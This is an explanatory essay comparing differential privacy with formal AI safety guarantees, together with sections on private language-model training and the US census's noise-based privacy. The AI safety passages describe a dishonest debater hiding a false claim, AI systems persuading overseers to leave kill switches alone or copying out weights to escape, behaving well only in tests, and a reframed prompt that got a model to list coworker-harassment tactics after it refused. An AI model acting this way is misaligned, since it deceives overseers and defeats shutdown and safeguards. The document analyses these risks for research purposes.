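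A cost model also graded the answers, so any harmful answer that it misclassified counted as safe. A simple filter that replaced every over-budget answer with a fixed, harmless refusal would score 100% on this measure. The theorem assumes that a low cost means little harm, which is the difficult part to show. Ji and colleagues also leave jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, to future work.

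### Debates that an honest system can win

Human judgement could replace a learned score, but people can't check every line of a huge program. In AI debate, two AI systems argue in front of a person, who judges only a small point at the end. Suppose one system submits a large change to a program, and the other objects that one function returns the wrong value. After a few exchanges, the dispute might narrow to which version of a software library is installed, which the judge can look up.

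A dishonest debater can defeat this method by hiding a false claim among many true ones. For example, both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime. The dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but finding a false one may require factoring the number, which can be infeasible even for a powerful system.

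*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. A prover divides her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives a probability for each. The prover then picks one and bets on whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, and human judgement settles the last round.

Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. After another such round, the error is about 0.01. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so hiding the false claim adds little to it.

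Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a suitable argument can earn a certain minimum reward against any estimator. They also prove that for every prover, including a dishonest one, some estimator with a limited multiple of her computing power can keep her average reward close to what her correct answers earn.

In a suitable argument, the prover can answer every smaller question and the conclusion is *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most x, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρx. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. The method rejects some correct arguments because they are not stable enough.

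If the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds as well as possible, the theorem guarantees that the prover's best strategy gives the right answer with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error rate. The guarantee requires suitable arguments to exist for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of times the debaters can split a claim. With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 1%, guaranteeing right answers on 95% of questions requires suitable arguments for all but about one in 410,000. At these settings, the bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of about 170 billion. Real debates may need much less computing power, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

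The guarantee is about an equilibrium of a game. It applies to trained systems only if training gets close to that equilibrium and the human judgements in the last round are correct. It also holds only on average over questions, so a system could answer routine questions honestly and lie about the few where lying matters most. The mathematics may also contain mistakes. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected a faulty definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

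### Proofs about an agent with known goals

Nayebi's proof about accepting correction starts from an agent with five goals, in order of priority: deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, limiting its side effects, and doing its task. Their weights are meant to ensure that no gain on the task can make up for violating a safety goal.

His theorem about a single decision extends to several rounds, in which the agent can also create other agents with the same goals. This version allows small errors in the agent's scores and planning, but its premises exclude most real tasks. Its discount factor γ sets how much the agent values the next round relative to the present one. Every safety margin between the weights must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights. The smallest margin is always less than a fifth of that sum, however large the weights are, so γ must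 be below 1/11. Such an agent values an outcome ten rounds away less than one 25-billionth as much as the same outcome now.

The bound on failure also grows very quickly with the number of rounds. A violation in a late round barely reduces the agent's discounted total, so a nearly perfect plan could still include one. The bound therefore multiplies the errors by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² and so on, with one term per round. For ten rounds, this multiplier is more than 2.5 billion. A separate bound covers gradual loss of human control, measured from 0 to 1. If nothing else goes wrong for ten rounds, this bound guarantees only that the chance of the loss passing 0.9 is at most about 96%.

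A more basic problem is that the theorem assumes the agent pursues these five goals. Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning task of learning accurate scores for each goal. But his premises require the scores to be accurate in every possible situation, while training normally makes them accurate only on average. A developer would also have to show that the trained network acts on the scores, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

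An earlier proof instead relies on an assumption about the world. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) designed a safety layer that makes an agent accept changes to its goals, and proved that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes". A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

### What undecidability rules out

Nayebi proves that no program can correctly determine, for every finished agent, whether it is safe, so a universal checker can't replace these premises. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P and does something forbidden if P ever finishes. This agent is safe exactly when P runs forever. A universal safety checker could therefore determine which programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

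As with differential privacy, developers can get round this by accepting only systems that come with a proof.

Another way round the result is to limit the agent's running time. If an agent uses a finite number of coin tosses and stops after a fixed number of steps in a known simulated environment, someone could in principle check every possible run. Nayebi also claims that a fast randomised test can decide whether the chance of forbidden behaviour within that time is exactly zero. This is almost certainly wrong, though random testing can show that such behaviour is rare. An agent could guess a random solution to a hard puzzle and misbehave only if the guess is right. Its chance of misbehaving is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so the test could quickly tell, for any puzzle with easily checked solutions, whether a solution exists. Most computer scientists believe no fast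 method can do this.

### What limits from outside can enforce

Parts of all three alignment properties could be enforced the way DP-SGD enforces privacy, by limiting a system's inputs, outputs or influence regardless of its aims.

For **catastrophic action**, this works where people can list the dangerous routes. Dalrymple and colleagues mention machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. A proof about the login software covers a malicious AI system as well as a careless one, but it doesn't cover a system that persuades an employee to log in on its behalf. Covering routes that go through people, or that nobody has listed, still requires a world model or a baseline that rarely takes them.

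**Shutdown** is more promising, because a switch can be outside the system it controls. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI chips with a remote kill switch, or chips that stop working after a set time. The developer could then prove that the hardware stops, whatever the software does. Limits on outgoing data could also make it harder for a system to escape by copying itself elsewhere. If a model's weights fill a terabyte and the hardware allows one megabit per second out, sending a full copy takes about three months. But these measures don't stop a system from persuading its overseers to leave the switch alone or extend the chips' time limit. Soares's requirement that the system should not manipulate its programmers concerns its aims and its effect on people, which a proof about the hardware doesn't cover.

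**Deception** is the hardest to limit from outside, though one form of it has a close parallel in differential privacy. A system can behave well in tests and badly in real use only if it can tell the two apart from its inputs. Suppose developers made the inputs so similar that any set of them is at most e^ε times as likely in one setting as in the other. The system's behaviour is computed from those inputs, which makes it a form of post-processing, so the probability of any behaviour could differ between the settings by at most the same factor. At ε = 0.1, anything the system does in 1% of real cases would also occur in at least 0.9% of tests, even if it were trying to hide.

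Making the inputs that similar would be very difficult. A real job involves thousands of messages, files and dates, and the small clues in each add up. Even a perfect match would expose only deception that the testers can recognise. A system that always reports facts selectively would behave identically in both settings, and could mislead the testers as easily as it could mislead anyone else.

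## How much usefulness does a guarantee cost, and who decides?

A system that does nothing is perfectly safe, so anyone judging a guarantee needs to know how much usefulness it takes away. Differential privacy has a formula for this loss when it is applied to simple statistics, but only experimental measurements when it is applied to language models. For AI safety, there is little more than a proof that some loss is unavoidable.

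### The cost for a simple statistic

Suppose a hospital publishes the share of its n patients who smoke. One patient changes the number of smokers by at most 1, so the hospital adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to that number. The average size of such noise equals its scale. After the hospital divides by n, the average error in the share is

1/(εn)

At ε = 0.1, the noise changes the count by an average of 10 people, whatever the hospital's size. That is 10 percentage points for a hospital with 100 patients and 0.001 percentage points for one with a million. The table compares this with sampling error, which arises because the patients are only a sample of the people the hospital wants to learn about. The table's figures are for a hospital where about half the patients smoke.

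| Patients | Average error from privacy noise (points) | Average sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

Above about 600 patients, the noise matters less than sampling error. More data can also allow stricter privacy, since a hospital with ten times as many patients can divide ε by ten and publish an equally accurate figure. Similarly, according to *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a private algorithm with enough data can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error on many learning tasks.

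The loss of accuracy stays large for small groups. If 100 of a million patients have a certain disease, an estimate of the share of those 100 who smoke is still off by about 10 percentage points on average. In slides on its draft guidelines, NIST warned that differential privacy can create or amplify systemic bias in this way. A better method of adding noise wouldn't help much, because each of the 100 patients can change the answer by one percentage point, and the noise has to hide that change.

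Publishing more statistics with the same total ε also makes each one less accurate. If the hospital publishes 1,000 shares with a total ε of 0.1, the basic composition rule leaves 0.0001 for each. The noise in each share then averages 10,000 people, or 1 percentage point even with a million patients.

### The cost for a language model

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters and then the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report training it with DP-SGD, which clips each example's influence and adds noise. Their guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

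The training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, so δ is about one divided by the number of sequences. The usual advice is to keep δ far smaller, because a δ this large permits an algorithm that publishes whole records at random. DP-SGD doesn't do this, which makes the large δ less worrying.

The table gives VaultGemma's scores beside those of two ordinary models, in per cent.

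| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a text) | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so Sinha and McKenna (2025) estimate in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the VaultGemma model, that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates somewhat how much usefulness is lost to privacy, because VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's older design and training recipe.

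The gap is widest in general knowledge. Sinha and McKenna explain that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, VaultGemma has essentially not learned it. DP-SGD suppresses a small town's population along with a patient's diagnosis because it cannot distinguish harmless facts from private ones.

Developers also need more computing power to train privately. The noise in each training step has a fixed size, so it matters less when the program averages over more examples. VaultGemma's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences, and training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 chips. Sinha and McKenna advise anyone training privately to use a much smaller model and much larger batches than they would without privacy. They also found that raising ε brings diminishing returns unless the developer also adds computing power or data.

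Newer research has found that private training can also make a model's writing less factually accurate, which these benchmarks don't measure. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues trained GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. They then gave it titles, asked it to write the articles, and used another model to check each claim against the originals. On AI topics too recent to be in GPT-J's original training data, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 33.8% after private training with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8. GPT-J scored 32.9% without any training on the articles, so at ε = 8 it seems to have learned nothing useful about these topics.

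Despite this gap in its knowledge, the model didn't write less. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads the model's predictions over more possible next tokens, which makes false continuations more likely. Five graduate students also checked a sample of the articles by hand. Among the more accurate articles, the source supported 54% of claims with ordinary training and 32% with ε = 16. The problem didn't show up in perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and the private model often scored better. A hospital that chose a private model by its perplexity could get one that makes more false claims about patients' illnesses.

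A larger ε doesn't necessarily improve accuracy much. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, sorted news stories by topic with 90.1% accuracy after ordinary training, 75.3% with ε = 3 and 77.1% with ε = 8. Moving from 3 to 8 raises the bound on how much probabilities can change from a factor of 20 to a factor of about 3,000, but improves accuracy by less than 2 points. On a harder test, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the scores were 79.5%, 46.2% and 48.3%. At least with these settings, most of the accuracy loss comes from having any guarantee at all, which is a good reason to choose the stricter one.

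### Helping a defender without helping an attacker

A quantilizer's q trades usefulness against safety much as ε does, but commercial AI systems have no such setting. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, and a refusal can also harm someone who had a good reason to ask.

In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) describe telling Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asking for strategies. It refused. When they instead said that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them, it listed tactics to watch for. Anyone who wants to upset a coworker can use the second prompt and follow the list. A cleverer answer might help only the honest user, and Mattsson and colleagues ask whether such an answer is always possible.

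In their model, a defender and an attacker play one round of a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Both know the payoffs but may lack the computing power to find their best strategies. A far more powerful AI gives advice that both can read.

Suppose a guard can watch only one of two doors. A burglar steals $3,000 if he enters by an unwatched front door and $1,000 if he enters by an unwatched back door. The guard does best to choose at random, watching the front door three quarters of the time, because she then loses $750 on average whichever door he picks. The burglar also does best to choose at random, so that he steals the same amount on average whichever door she watches. If he tries the front door with probability x, he needs 3,000x = 1,000(1 − x), so x = 1/4.

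Either of them can work this out with two doors, but with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones are worth using. If the guard is advised to use a particular strategy, the burglar can learn from that advice which options she uses and check which of his own do best against them. He then only has to solve a set of linear equations like the one above.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that this works in almost all zero-sum games, so the following can't all be true:

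1. The AI always tells the defender enough to compute her best strategy.
2. In at least one game, the attacker doesn't learn enough to compute his.
3. The AI gives both the same advice, because it can't tell them apart.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can solve linear equations and every problem the defender can. It matters only if the attacker couldn't find his strategy without advice. In the basic version, this requires that some problems with fast solutions can't be split effectively among many processors, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. That isn't a very realistic limit on attackers, since an ordinary laptop can solve quite large zero-sum games.

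A second version uses a harder problem. The defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker's best odds depend on whether the guards can be split into two groups of exactly equal total strength. No known method can determine this quickly in every case, but a good strategy for the defender reveals the answer.

The theorem is less alarming than its title suggests, because it measures harm by what the attacker can compute, not by what the defender loses. A guard who follows the advice loses at most $750 on average, however much the burglar knows. The advice makes her worse off only if she would otherwise have gained more from his mistakes. Guards who never asked for advice are most at risk, because they now face a better-informed burglar.

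The result is also all-or-nothing. The theorem doesn't quantify how much less the attacker would learn if the AI gave slightly worse advice, so it offers no equivalent of 1/(εn). Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off is hard to measure in their model.

The results are more encouraging in a model where the AI knows facts that the players don't. In one game, half of the possible facts are useful only to the defender and the other half only to the attacker. If the AI announces everything, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it announces only the facts that help her, her payoff rises to 3/4 and the attacker gains nothing. The AI can therefore sometimes avoid the trade-off completely by choosing what to say.

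In another game, though, an AI that wants to help the defender makes her worse off. She is equally likely to be strong or weak, and if the attacker doesn't know which, he makes only a minor attack. An AI that can vouch for her will do so whenever she is strong, because this deters the attacker. He then takes its silence as proof that she is weak and launches a major attack. Her average payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. The AI could prevent this by committing in advance to say nothing, but it can't make such commitments in this model.

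Mattsson and colleagues leave open what happens over long conversations, when the AI itself has limited abilities, or when the two sides start with different beliefs. They chose zero-sum games partly because help and harm are hard to define elsewhere, but most real requests aren't part of such a game.

### Does safety have anything like sample size?

With more data, differential privacy sacrifices less usefulness. Information about users might similarly reduce the usefulness lost to a safety guarantee, because it weakens the third condition. Developers already release some new models only to approved users at first. Mattsson and colleagues suggest that an AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim could answer more easily than an attacker.

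Suppose an honest user gives a convincing answer to each question 90% of the time and an attacker 50% of the time. With 20 independent questions and a pass mark of 15, about 99% of honest users and 2% of attackers pass. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 36, nearly all honest users pass, and so do about 0.1% of attackers. The extra questions make the system more helpful and less harmful, just as data from more patients allows a hospital both better accuracy and stricter privacy.

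This probably wouldn't last, because attackers learn, unlike patients in a database, who don't adapt to the noise. Attackers can share answers that worked, or behave well for several rounds before asking for what they want. Collecting so much information about users would also damage their privacy.

Vetting users doesn't stop a system from deceiving its overseers or resisting shutdown. For those problems, the closest thing to sample size is the number of demonstrations available to a pessimistic imitator. With more demonstrations, the imitator needs less help but keeps the same guarantee. But nobody knows how to build such an imitator for a large model.

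### Who chooses ε?

A hospital can use the formula to calculate how much accuracy it gives up at each ε, but someone still has to decide how much accuracy a patient's privacy is worth. In practice, the organisation that wants to use the data has usually decided.

Apple announced in June 2016 that it would collect some user data with differential privacy, adding the noise on each device so that even Apple would not see the true data. It didn't publish its ε. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) reverse-engineered the software to find it, in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Each item that a computer sent had an ε of 1 or 2, which is normal in research, but a computer could send several items a day, for a total ε of up to 16. Links to content inside apps accounted for 10 of that 16. The allowance was renewed every day, so the total could reach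 480 after a month, and Tang and colleagues found no lifetime limit.

Other organisations were choosing very different values. For *Differential Privacy in Practice* (2019), Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan interviewed 11 people in 2016 at seven organisations, all the users of differential privacy they knew of. One organisation had a total ε of 0.1, which the interviewee called "an arbitrary choice". Another was considering a yearly ε between 1 and 4. Some had run simulations to find an ε that kept the results useful, and some had started from an earlier system's value. Only one approach put protection first, by working out what an attacker could do and choosing ε to prevent it.

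The values in the table look comparable but protect different things.

| System | ε | Unit or period | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation interviewed in 2016 | 0.1 | Total budget | 1.1 times |
| Another | 1 to 4 | One year | 2.7 to 55 times |
| Apple's macOS 10.12 | 16 | One day of a user's data | 8.9 million times |
| VaultGemma | 2 | 1,024 tokens | 7.4 times |
| GPT-J in the hallucination study | 8 or 16 | 512 tokens | 3,000 or 8.9 million times |

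Explaining a budget inside an organisation was also difficult. Interviewees told Dwork and colleagues that simulations with sliders persuaded their coworkers, but theorems didn't. One said non-technical staff struggled to accept that they couldn't ask any more questions once the budget had run out. Renewing the budget daily, as Apple does, avoids having to explain this, but it removes the limit the budget was supposed to set.

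Dwork and colleagues proposed a public Epsilon Registry where every organisation using differential privacy would disclose its ε for each item, its unit of protection, how fast the privacy loss builds up, when it stops using the data, and why it made these choices. They doubted that companies would volunteer this information and called for a law requiring it. The proposal seems sensible because publishing ε reveals nothing about anyone's data and costs little. Few people would understand the entries, but experts and regulators could use them to expose companies whose guarantees meant little.

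NIST published the final version of Near, Darais and colleagues' *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025. The guidelines give buyers and regulators a common way to examine claims of differential privacy, but they are advice and don't require any particular ε. The US Census Bureau published the ε it chose for the 2020 census.

### When a guarantee means very little

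A differentially private algorithm guarantees almost no privacy if ε is large. Suppose again that an insurer has a 1% chance of refusing Alice if she stays out of a study. At ε = 5, taking part could raise that chance to as much as 99.3% without violating the guarantee.

This doesn't mean that her risk would be that high. Dwork and colleagues compare two ways of finding out how many people floss. One publishes everybody's name and flossing habits, and the other publishes only the exact total. Neither adds noise, so both have an infinite ε, but the first is much worse for privacy. We therefore can't judge how well people are protected from a large ε alone, although a small ε always means good protection for the chosen unit.

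A small unit of protection has a similar effect, even when ε is small. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a film service that protects each viewing separately. It can hide whether a customer watched a particular pornographic film while revealing that he watches a lot of pornography.

VaultGemma's unit of privacy is small in this sense. Its training data could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee applies to each copy separately. For seven copies of a sequence, the group privacy rule raises ε from 2 to 14, which corresponds to a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million. Someone who has written a hundred long blog posts has even less protection for facts that appear in all of them.

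VaultGemma's guarantee protects text that appears once in its training data but is weak for text that appears often. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training samples and found none for which it produced the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, instead chose about 14,500 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection often used for training. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained in a similar way but without differential privacy. Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect Google's training data, but their result is what the guarantee would lead one to expect.

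Defenders of large ε values reply that real leakage is often far below the proven limit. A diagram on the blog *Ted is writing things* shows why the two can differ: a proof gives an upper bound on the risk, an attack gives a lower bound, and the actual risk is somewhere between them. The proof covers even an attacker who knows every record but one, and few real attackers know that much. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* accepts that useful models often need an ε so large that the guarantee means little in theory. It recommends attacking one's own model to see what leaks, but not as a substitute for the proof.

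This is a fair defence of using differential privacy with a large ε over not using it. Clipping and noise limit what a model memorises even when the proven bound is weak. But the reassurance then comes from the attacks used to test the model, and VaultGemma shows how much their results depend on which text the testers choose. An organisation that relies on such tests should say so instead of presenting its ε as the reason for trust.

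### Thresholds that AI companies write for themselves

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide how much risk to accept. Several have published policies that require stronger precautions once their models reach a certain level of capability or danger. They usually describe these thresholds in words, and each company writes the thresholds it has to obey and decides when they have been met.

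In November 2026, for example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in an amended S-1 (the document a US company files before selling shares to the public) that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration.

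Acting on expectation can be reasonable. Differential privacy also limits harm in advance, because a data holder who waited to observe a leak would be too late. In this case, acting on expectation also led the company to declare the threshold met sooner than its observations alone would have. But outsiders can check a privacy bound more reliably than a forecast. Anyone who knows a data holder's algorithm can recalculate its ε, and competent people will get the same bound. They could still disagree about how much AI will speed up research next year, and a company that wanted to avoid extra precautions could sincerely expect a smaller speedup.

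Companies also have an incentive to be lenient. Nearly all the organisations that Dwork and colleagues interviewed favoured usefulness over privacy when they chose ε, and an AI developer racing its competitors has much more at stake.

Dwork and colleagues suggested that their registry could be a model for other opaque systems. A version for AI risk could require each company to publish what would count as crossing a threshold, what evidence it used, who made the decision and what changed as a result. It could also require a unit for each risk estimate, because a risk of one in a million per action is very different from one in a million per year. Companies can't yet calculate most of these risks, so many entries would be rough estimates or admissions that nobody knows. Regulators could still question these entries and compare one company's estimates with another's.

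## Why did the US census adopt differential privacy, and why has the government since banned it?

The US Census Bureau disclosed far more about its use of differential privacy than most organisations do. For the 2020 census, it published its ε, its code and its test results, and it spent years explaining them to the people who use its figures. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned the method.

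### Secret answers and public tables

Title 13 of the US Code makes it a crime for Census Bureau staff to publish anything that identifies the data a particular person supplied. Confidentiality is also widely seen as critical to getting people to respond, as Dwork (2026) notes in *An American privacy emergency*, an open letter with many co-signers.

From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau protected the census mainly by swapping records. Suppose a block has one Korean family, with two adults and two children. The Bureau might swap its record with that of a white family of the same size in another town. Both blocks keep the right number of adults and children, but the tables now put the Korean family in the wrong place.

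The Bureau never said how many households it swapped, because an attacker could have used that information to undo the protection. Users therefore couldn't calculate the error that swapping caused, and many treated the tables as exact.

### The reconstruction experiment

Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that enough accurate totals can be used to reconstruct the records behind them. Researchers led by John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, tested this on the 2010 census. They searched for individual records that fitted 6.2 billion published statistics, about 20 for each of the 309 million people counted.

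For example, suppose one table for a very small block lists a woman aged 30 to 34, a man aged 35 to 39 and a boy under 5, and another lists one Black female and two white males. The woman must be Black, although neither table gives age and race together. Tables for larger areas gave ages in single years, which helped narrow the ranges.

The researchers reconstructed a record for every person, listing their block, sex, age, race and whether they were Hispanic. Of these records, 46% matched a real one exactly, and 71% matched when the age was allowed to be off by a year.

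They then looked for the same people in lists with names and addresses. An attacker who finds a 34-year-old woman on the same block in a commercial database can attach her name to the reconstructed record and learn the race and ethnicity she reported.

| Source of names and addresses | Apparent matches | Correct matches | Correct matches as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial databases | 138 million | 52 million | 17% |
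| The Bureau's own records | 238 million | 179 million | 58% |

The second row is a worst case, since few attackers would have lists as good as the Bureau's.

### How much of this was luck?

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper of the University of Minnesota objected that the Bureau had not compared its results with random guessing, like a clinical trial without a control group. A random guess at an age and sex has roughly a 45% chance of matching someone in a block of 100 people. When Ruggles and Van Riper simulated such guesses for the whole country, 53% matched someone on the block. Guessing that a person has the block's most common race and ethnicity is right about 78% of the time. Combining the two gives a 41% match rate on all four characteristics, not far below the Bureau's 46%.

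Also, about 62% of the apparent matches in the attack with commercial databases were wrong, and an outsider would have struggled to tell which.

In 2023, Abowd and colleagues gave a fuller answer, with a better test. They showed that in 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that the reconstruction was perfect, with ages in the ranges that the block tables used. In these blocks, they picked out 3.4 million people who were the only person of their age and sex on the block and whose race or ethnicity differed from the most common one there. The reconstruction gave the correct race and ethnicity for 95% of these people, while guessing the most common one on the block would be wrong for all of them.

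The critics were right that the first experiment's headline figures needed a baseline, but chance can't explain the later result. It shows that the 2010 tables exposed the answers of real people who stood out from their neighbours. These people make up about 1% of the population, compared with 17% in the first experiment. Title 13 protects every answer, so the Bureau can't make an exception for race, even though neighbours and data brokers often know it already and revealing it may do little harm.

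### How the 2020 system worked

The Bureau announced in December 2018 that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026), the Bureau had tried several alternatives, and differential privacy kept the statistics most useful while still preventing the attack.

The program that produced the redistricting data, called TopDown, worked roughly like this:

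1. Sort the people in each area into 2,016 groups, by race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of housing.
2. Add random noise to these counts, and to various totals of them, separately for the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks.
3. Find national figures that fit the noisy national counts as closely as possible, using only whole numbers of zero or more.
4. Divide the national figures among the states so that they add up, guided by the noisy state counts. Then divide each state's figures among its counties, and continue down to the blocks.

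Adding noise separately at each geographic level keeps the figures for large areas accurate. Suppose a county has 1,000 blocks, and the noise added to each block's population count has a standard deviation of 5. Adding up the blocks would typically give a county total that is off by about 160 people. A separate count for the whole county, with the same amount of noise, would typically be off by about 5.

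The Bureau added no noise to some figures. It kept state populations exact because they determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. It also kept exact counts of the homes in each block and of facilities such as prisons and student dormitories. The ε doesn't cover what these exact figures reveal.

The third and fourth steps introduce a bias that tends to move people from large groups to small ones. Most of the 2,016 groups are empty in most blocks, and noise makes about half of these zeros negative. A block can't have −3 residents, so the program raises such counts to zero. Suppose a town has 1,000 people in one group and 20 empty groups, and the noise moves each count up or down by an average of 5. After the program raises the negative counts to zero, the empty groups have an average of 2.5 people each, or 50 in total. To keep the town's population at 1,000,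 the program then has to take about 50 people from the large group. TopDown fits the counts with a more sophisticated method, but its errors are in the same direction.

This correction is post-processing, so it doesn't affect the privacy guarantee. The Bureau applied it to give users tables that looked like the ones they were used to. The uncorrected counts are right on average, and the Bureau later published them as a separate file, but some are negative, and local officials would find it hard to use a table that gives their town −3 residents of some group.

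### An ε of 19.61

In April 2021 the Bureau published two sets of test data, one with a total ε of 4.5 and the other with 12.2, and users complained that the figures weren't accurate enough. In June a committee of senior Bureau officials chose a final ε of 19.61, made up of 17.14 for the tables about people and 2.47 for the tables about housing, with a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. One aim was to keep the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population within 5 percentage points of its share in the census count at least 95% of the time, in any area with 500 or more people.

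An ε of 19.61 lets one person's data change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 330 million, so the theorem guarantees very little by itself. The Bureau also relied on experiments, in which its reconstruction attack no longer worked against the new system.

### What the noise did to districts and small places

Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the April 2021 data by drawing electoral districts with them. They found that the data systematically undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts, so the errors didn't cancel out when they combined precincts into districts. They also warned that the noise would probably lead to violations of the "one person, one vote" rule. Mapmakers often make a state's congressional districts equal to within one person, and districts balanced on the noisy figures won't be balanced on the original ones.

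Aloni Cohen, Moon Duchin and colleagues were less worried. In their tests, errors largely cancelled in districts built from larger pieces, and the noise did little to prevent courts from detecting racially polarised voting. Kenny and Imai's group revisited the subject in 2024 using the final settings and concluded that TopDown's output was about as accurate as swapped data. They found that the errors from both methods were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could matter in places with few people.

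Those other errors are large. In a follow-up survey, the Bureau estimated that the 2020 census had missed about 3.5% of Florida's population, roughly three quarters of a million people. The noise did not change Florida's total at all. Equal districts had always been equal only according to the published count, but people could ignore this under swapping because it left each block's published population unchanged.

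Users could see the problem in the small places that Kenny's group mentions. In 2022 the New York Times reported that the 2020 census listed 14 residents for a Chicago block that consists entirely of a bend in the river. The Bureau advised users to ignore figures for single blocks and add blocks together. That works for a city neighbourhood but not for a village of 90 people that occupies one or two blocks.

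danah boyd and Jayshree Sarathy, who study the social side of data, argued in 2022 that the two sides disagreed about what census data are. Many users treated the published counts as facts. Computer scientists treated them as the output of an algorithm with a known error. The counts had never been plain facts, since the Bureau had always filled in missing answers, removed duplicates and swapped records. But people had been able to act as if they were, and laws and budgets depended on this. The Bureau presented differential privacy as a technical improvement, so it was poorly prepared for users who felt that it had started to publish false numbers. Better explanations of ε wouldn't have helped much, because these users weren't asking about ε.

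### Too early in Alabama, too late in Florida

Alabama sued in March 2021, with support from 16 other states. It argued that federal law entitles states to real population counts for redistricting and that deliberately altered figures don't qualify. In June a three-judge federal court ruled that the challenge was premature, because the Bureau hadn't yet published the final data and any harm was speculative. Alabama dropped the case in September.

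Florida Republicans sued in September 2025, claiming that differential privacy and the Bureau's method of estimating missing counts for places such as nursing homes had together deprived Florida of two House seats. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida dismissed the complaint in *University of South Florida College Republicans v. Secretary of Commerce* (2026) because the plaintiffs had missed a four-year deadline, by about a month even on the most generous count. Neither court decided whether differential privacy was lawful.

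The claim about lost seats would have been hard to support anyway, since the Bureau added no noise to the state totals. The plaintiffs dropped differential privacy from their next complaint and kept only their objections to how the Bureau fills in missing data. In July, *Federal court nixes challenge by Byron Donalds, GOP college groups* (Perry, 2026) reported that the court had dismissed that version too. In October, the government asked the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal (Department of Justice, *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*).

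### The order of June 2026

Opponents of the noise succeeded instead through the Bureau's parent department, the Department of Commerce. Its Department Administrative Order 216-26, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), took effect on 4 June 2026 and covers all statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The order lists accurate and objective information as a primary objective and states that "any use of noise infusion is inconsistent with the Department's policies".

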